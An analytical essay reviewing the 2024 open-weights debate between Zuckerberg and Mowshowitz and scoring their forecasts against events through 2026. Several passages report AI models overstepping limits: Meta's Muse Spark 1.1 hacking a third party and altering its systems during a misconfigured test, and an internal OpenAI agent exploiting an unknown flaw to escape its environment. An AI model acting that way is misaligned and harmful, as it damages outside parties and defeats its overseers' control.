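Mowshowitz calls it "Obvious Nonsense" that giving away the best models would help America stay ahead, and notes that nobody maintains Linux for that purpose. A commenter replied that the claim was coherent, if a little jingoistic, because both countries could gain from what developers build on open models, but America could gain more than China. The correction is fair, since a lead grows whenever the leader gains more than its rival, and America has many startups and cloud companies that can use a free model. But those who are behind usually have more to learn from a published model than those who are ahead.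 Zuckerberg offers no evidence about which effect is larger, so he shows only that open weights might extend America's lead. His argument from theft still works as a warning about poor security, but that is a reason to improve security.

### Why Meta would give its models away

Zuckerberg also explains how Meta benefits from releasing Llama's weights. After Meta's experience with Apple, he does not want to depend on a rival's platform again. He says Llama needs many outside users so that others will build tools and chips around it. He does not think publishing a model gives away a massive advantage, because he expects competitors to have models nearly as good. He also says the release does not reduce Meta's revenue much, since Meta, unlike the closed companies, does not sell access to its models. Mowshowitz says that Zuckerberg ignores other firms' financial incentives, but the point about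 selling access touches on them.

Mowshowitz sees a contradiction between claiming that Meta can safely give Llama away because others have similarly strong models and claiming that Meta has to build Llama at great cost to avoid being stuck with someone else's model.

A commenter refuted this objection by explaining how Meta could have excellent models to choose from and still fear being locked in. A developer in 2024 could choose among several good models, the commenter explained, but they were all closed, and anyone who invested heavily in one would find it hard to leave. An open model would protect Meta even if it were slightly worse, as long as the added freedom made up for the difference in quality.

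Mowshowitz's argument that Apple was right to block Meta's plans is weaker still. He asked Claude and Llama for examples of what Apple had stopped, and they gave him rather different lists. Even if Apple was right, Meta could still want to escape its restrictions. The commenter noted that Meta had kept the operating system of its own Quest headsets closed and could stop users from installing outside software on them. That makes Zuckerberg look less like the "True Believer" Mowshowitz describes and more like a businessman who favours openness where a rival might otherwise control the platform. If so, Zuckerberg's reasons give Meta a motive to publish competitive models for as long as it fears lock-in. They don't show whether a particular model is safe to publish, or whether Meta would keep publishing once it was ahead.

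Another commenter suggested that Meta could provide most of the benefits without releasing any weights. It could offer a cheap, permissive interface that allowed fine-tuning, work with a few research groups, and promise not to delete customers' data or their tuned models. Someone replied that nobody could rely on such a promise, because Meta might close the service, go bankrupt or change its chief executive, and copyright claims could force it to take a customer's model down. None of these events would remove a copy on the customer's own machine. The first commenter conceded that the argument was stronger than it had seemed.

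This exchange suggests that, under Mowshowitz's upper limit, a hospital could still own a model below the limit but would have to rent any model above it, and risk the supplier changing the terms. That is a real loss, though a smaller one than Zuckerberg's comparison with a world of closed models implies.

### The essay of August 2026

Two years later, on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg set out his views at much greater length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He leaves out Linux, Apple and the thumb drive, but still argues that open systems are more secure because more people can inspect them, and that defenders will have more compute. He now answers almost every question by appealing to the balance of power, which took up a paragraph in 2024, and he applies this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2024 he had also argued that openness would keep power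 from concentrating in a few companies, but Mowshowitz hardly addressed that argument.

Zuckerberg's new illustration is a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, he argues, that person could win in court while being in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity. The comparison works best when two sides compete under rules and a judge decides between them, so it applies less well to a new virus. Zuckerberg is more cautious about biological and chemical weapons, and calls for humility because there are few precedents. He wants tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments, and says that if harmful examples emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta could do that with a closed model, but after publishing the weights it could change only its next release, which was Mowshowitz's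 complaint in 2024.

Zuckerberg has moved towards Mowshowitz's view of the contest between attackers and defenders. He now writes that defenders will in some cases have more advanced models as well as more compute. He also proposes that the leading labs give the government versions of new models that are still in training, along with engineers to help repair critical systems. This would give defenders the head start that was missing from his 2024 argument, at least for the systems the government chose to protect.

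The essay is also in tension with what Zuckerberg said about China in 2024, when he argued that publishing a model gave away no massive advantage. Now he says that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", and he supports export controls on chips because they have slowed foreign labs. He could reconcile these views by publishing only models that rivals can already match, but the essay doesn't propose this. He also opposes restrictions on foreign open models and defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Chan and Ortutay (2026) point out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the Trump administration had vowed to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Zuckerberg's principle would justify distillation by those companies as much as by Meta.

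The largest addition is a long discussion of existential risk, which the letter covered in a few sentences. Zuckerberg thinks the greatest danger would come from labs that train powerful models and keep them private, because no other system could check the result. He wants many agents with different goals to compete, much as people and businesses do. In 2024, Mowshowitz had described almost the same situation as a way for people to lose control, since competition pushes them to hand authority to their agents. They disagree about the effects of competition, and transparency would not settle that disagreement.

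Zuckerberg partly admits the problem. He writes that once AI can improve itself, any lab that does not let it direct a substantial share of the lab's compute towards self-improvement will fall behind. His letter had not allowed for this kind of harm, which comes from everyone following their own incentives. He proposes that people direct the significant majority of the world's machine intelligence. But he also says that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of power. If such systems ran on a fifth of the compute, they would have 0.2 × 100 = 20 units of intelligence, against 0.8 for the AI that people direct. His proposal works only if the labs quickly pass the improvements on to that AI, and he does not explain what would make them do so.

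He also argues that people will not adopt agents they do not trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, developers will have solved alignment (the problem of getting AI to do what people want). But popularity shows at most that agents satisfy their own users, and a landlord's agent could serve the landlord faithfully while treating every tenant badly.

Mowshowitz had wanted Zuckerberg to accept that some models would be too dangerous to publish. By July 2025 Zuckerberg had moved closer to this view, saying that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. In the 2026 essay he promises to publish "some" models, not all, and gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. This procedure could limit what Meta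 releases, but he still names no capability that would trigger a limit.

Critics divided over the essay differently than Mowshowitz's post would suggest. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that has long campaigned against Meta's business model, agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is vital to preventing a future in which oligarchs control everything. But its senior policy counsel, Matt Lane, told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rejected the whole plan. He asked how Meta could expect to control something far more capable than people when AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies.

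One of those attacks was on Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models. Zuckerberg cites the incident in support of open weights, because the company used widely available open models to patch its vulnerabilities. In *AI #181*, from the same month, Mowshowitz called the attack and the events behind it "the thing that matters", because the attacker was an internal OpenAI model. Open weights helped the defender, and the danger came from a model OpenAI had not released, but no bad actor set out to cause it.

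Mowshowitz still did not support wide distribution in December. In *AI #197* (2026), he warned that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying effects, especially if American companies' closed models were not far ahead of the rest. He was writing about that week's advances in breaking cryptography. People need time to replace the old systems before attackers can use the same methods.

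## How the forecasts of both men turned out

Zuckerberg forecast in his letter that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. He said much the same about Llama 4 in his interview with Rowan Cheung, but then conceded that it was too early to promise more than a "big leap".

### From Llama 4 to Muse Spark Open

Meta kept publishing weights at first. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) lists a "very underperforming" release of vision models in September 2024 and an improved 70B model that December. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, and Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion. It also previewed a far larger model, Behemoth.

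Mowshowitz's *Llama does not look good 4 anything* (2025) calls the reaction to Llama 4 by far the most negative he had seen to any model. Maverick had come second on Chatbot Arena, but visitors there had voted on a different version from the one Meta released. According to Williams's *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (2026), LeCun later admitted that the "results were fudged a little bit". Meta had tuned some models to do well on prominent benchmarks, reported their scores and then released others. On LiveBench, an independent benchmark, Maverick finished just behind an older 70B Llama that the Chinese company DeepSeek had fine-tuned.

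One commenter on the review was unsurprised, because Meta had used so little compute for training. The commenter estimated that Maverick took about 2.25 × 10^24 operations, 6% of the 405B's total, and that the leading closed models took around 3 × 10^26. Behemoth, with 288 billion parameters in use at a time and 30 trillion training tokens, would have taken 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion, or 5.2 × 10^25, about a third more than the 405B. Mowshowitz had presumed in 2024 that the largest Llama 4 would exceed the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 1047. Behemoth would have reached about half that threshold, and Meta never released the model.

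Meta then released no language model for a year. In June 2025 it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI group. The following month Zuckerberg said that Meta must be careful about what it opened, and Nolan took this as a sign that Meta might retreat.

The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include open models too. Wang later told Bloomberg that Muse Spark "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology. Telecom Live's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy* says Meta kept the model closed because of those risks. That explanation is consistent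 with Meta's safety report, which rated the model's biological risk "high" before safeguards.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Irregular, an outside firm that tests Meta's models, had misconfigured the test, leaving the model with internet access. The model exploited a security flaw in a third party's service. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a report in The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the victim's internal systems.

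ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens by saying that the model reached the internet "on its own". Meta blamed the faulty set-up in a statement quoted in the same story. Irregular likewise denied that the model had escaped from a closed test environment. In OpenAI's incident that summer, by contrast, the agent found an unknown flaw and used it to get out. The public accounts of Meta's case do not establish whether the model could tell that its target was real and not part of the exercise. Meta promised a report once it had finished investigating.

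Muse Spark 1.1 was a closed model, so the incident is not evidence of harm from open weights. But five days later Meta promised to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported the promise and the release of Muse Glimmer, a group of open models that Meta had distilled from Muse Spark and that were small enough to run on a laptop.

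Meta released the larger weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Three days earlier it had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*. Wang said that Meta would not open its strongest model but would keep releasing good open ones, according to *Meta首席AI官汪滔* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家.

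Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token, about a tenth as many as the 405B uses. Meta says that two Apple desktop computers can run it. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, though not all, use the model for free. Mowshowitz complained that the restrictions on Llama 4 handicap American companies, which obey them, while foreign companies and governments can ignore them, and the same objection applies to this licence.

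### The forecasts compared with events

| Forecast in July 2024 | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg: Llama will lead the industry from 2025 | Llama 4 was far behind, and Meta moved on to the Muse family | Wrong |
| Zuckerberg: open models, with Llama in front, will become the standard | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best models closed | Wrong so far |
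| Zuckerberg: most developers will come to use mainly open models | Closed models dominate the American market, but there is no full count of developers | Probably wrong |
| Zuckerberg: Meta will stay open generation after generation | Meta closed its best models and published weaker ones | Wrong about its best models |
| Mowshowitz: the 405B will do no serious harm | No known disaster; small-scale abuse is hard to trace | Probably right |
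| Mowshowitz: people will use the 405B mainly to train other models | Several known examples, but no measure of total use | Plausible, not settled |
| Mowshowitz: the 405B's largest effect will be to help rivals, above all China | The best-known Chinese cases used other Llama models | Not shown |
| Mowshowitz: Meta will keep releasing weights until someone stops it | Meta held back its best models without being forced to | Wrong, with a caveat that proved right |
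| Mowshowitz: open models will not become the standard | They had not | Right so far |

### Open models as the standard

Zuckerberg told Cheung that he had previously expected AI to develop as Linux did and had been wrong. Mowshowitz credited him for admitting this and "strongly" predicted that he would be wrong again. So far Mowshowitz has been right. Nolan's August article describes an American market increasingly dominated by companies that sell access to closed models.

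It is harder to establish whether most developers mainly use open models, because the answer depends on what one counts. A company might pay for a closed model to write its software and run a small open one on its own servers to sort customer emails. It would spend more on the closed model but might send more requests to the open one. Sales figures leave out use on private servers, and download figures don't show whether anyone still uses the copy. The forecast looks wrong on the available evidence, but a proper count could change that.

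Zuckerberg was closer to the truth when he told Cheung that there was no longer a big gap between open and closed models. The 405B came out ten weeks after GPT-4o and matched it on Epoch AI's index. Two years later, Nolan described open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot as getting "uncomfortably close to the American frontier". Nolan gives no figure for the gap, but the description suggests that open models had not caught up with closed ones but were still not far behind.

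Zuckerberg was wrong about who would supply open models. In August he still described it as a goal for American open models to be the best in the world. In October Meta announced Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open model, a comparison that left out the Chinese models.

Even a small lag between closed and open models gives companies with access to the best closed models some time to find flaws in their software before attackers can download an equally good model. Mowshowitz had wanted an upper limit on the capability of open models "at a given time", and the lag works a little like one, although no one chose its length and a single strong open release could shorten it.

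### Meta's retreat from its pledge

Mowshowitz saw "every reason to think" that Meta intended to keep publishing weights until someone stopped it, and nobody stopped it. In August 2026 the Trump administration told AI companies that open models would be exempt from its planned voluntary safety tests, according to Claims Journal. In Europe, Constantin notes, the AI Act's exemption for open-source models rewards Meta's choice to release one model openly and keep a stronger one closed.

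Mowshowitz had also allowed that the pledge might be "Hype, Big Talk, Cheap Talk", and he hoped it was. He reasoned that once Zuckerberg had decided to release the 405B, Zuckerberg had little incentive to sound less than fully committed until the day he held a model back. That describes what happened well. But Mowshowitz gave no probability for it, and his dismay at the letter came from taking the pledge seriously. He deserves some credit for the caveat, but the forecast was still wrong.

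It is less clear why Meta changed course, and Meta didn't explain the change in its October announcement. Wang says Muse Spark was too risky to publish, but six months later Meta published a newer version of it. The safety training Meta added hardly explains this, since users can remove it. Perhaps Meta had decided that existing open models already offered similar help, or perhaps the danger was never the only reason it kept the first version closed.

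Meta also had commercial reasons. In 2024, Zuckerberg could say that giving models away cost Meta little revenue because it did not sell access to them. Meta has since built its own developer interface, so a model it publishes can compete with its own service. It has also spent far more. Zuckerberg recalls committing something like $100 billion or $200 billion before seeing the new group's models (Cheeky Pint, 2026, in *Muse Wonder*).

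The policy Wang described in October keeps Meta's best model closed, which would make sense for business reasons alone. Mowshowitz asked in 2024 for a limit based on what a model can do, but this policy sets no level of danger above which a model must stay closed. If Meta builds something much stronger than Muse Wonder, the policy would let Meta publish Muse Wonder however dangerous it is, although Meta's safety framework and its independent directors could still object.

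### Harm from the 405B, and its uses

No known disaster involves the 405B, and the AI hacking incidents that made news in the summer of 2026 involved newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The harm it could still do is also shrinking, since attackers can now download much better models. Mowshowitz may also have been right that the 405B would add little to spam and phishing, but this is almost impossible to check, because nobody can tell from a scam email which model wrote it and Meta has no record of what people do with private copies.

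Two years without a disaster also count heavily against anyone who thought one likely, but they barely test Mowshowitz's "99%+" against a somewhat more worried estimate. If one person had put the chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 5%, they would have given the actual outcome probabilities of 99% and 95%, a ratio of only 1.04. One of the people Mowshowitz quotes offered Jeffrey Ladish a bet on how harmful the worst use of Llama 3 would be, and Mowshowitz thought Ladish should get favourable odds because a few rare events would account for most of the harm.

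Several developers used the 405B to make or improve other models, the use he thought would matter most. Meta itself used it to improve its 70B and 8B models. Nvidia cut it down to 253 billion parameters, and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research group, fine-tuned the base model for its Tülu 3 series. Willison (2025) noted Shisa V2 405B, which its makers presented as Japan's best language model. These developers published their results, but a bank that runs the 405B on confidential documents has no reason to announce it, so the public examples probably exaggerate the share of use that went into making other models.

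Mowshowitz had added that most people would fine-tune smaller models instead of the 405B. The Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned was one of these.

### Whether it helped China

Mowshowitz worried that the 405B would speed up America's rivals. He thought this would be its largest effect, though not yet a very big one. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and analysing intelligence, on a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Meta's terms prohibited military use, so the case supports his point that a licence would not stop people in China. But the researchers' paper dates from June 2024, before Meta had released the 405B.

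DeepSeek did not use the 405B directly either. In January 2025, it released 70B and 8B Llama models that it had fine-tuned on answers from R1, its own reasoning model. Meta's weights saved DeepSeek the work of training models of those sizes, and the 405B may have contributed indirectly because Meta had used it to improve smaller Llamas. But the skill that made the new models valuable was distilled from R1, a Chinese model, into Llama, an American one.

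Chinese labs could also have used the 405B privately, to write training data or grade the output of their own models. Only the labs know how much they did this, so the forecast can't be settled. There are reasons to doubt that the effect was large. The commenter on the Llama 4 review estimated that DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, with about a tenth of the compute Meta used for the 405B. V3 is also a mixture of experts, so DeepSeek could not simply have continued training the 405B's weights. Arthur Breitman, whom Mowshowitz quotes in disputing Zuckerberg's claims about secrecy, had "no doubt" that China could produce a model like Llama 3.1 by itself.

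Closed models can be a source of training data too. Chan and Ortutay report that Anthropic accused DeepSeek in 2026 of distilling its models. If the accusation is right, DeepSeek would still have had a better source of training data even if Meta had withheld the 405B.

By April 2025, Mowshowitz thought that Meta was copying DeepSeek. He presumed that Meta had taken Llama 4's mixture-of-experts design from DeepSeek's published models, and judged that Meta had fallen short despite having far greater resources. Less than a year earlier, in 2024, he had argued that a strong open model helps whoever is behind, and by his account Meta was now learning from a rival's open models.
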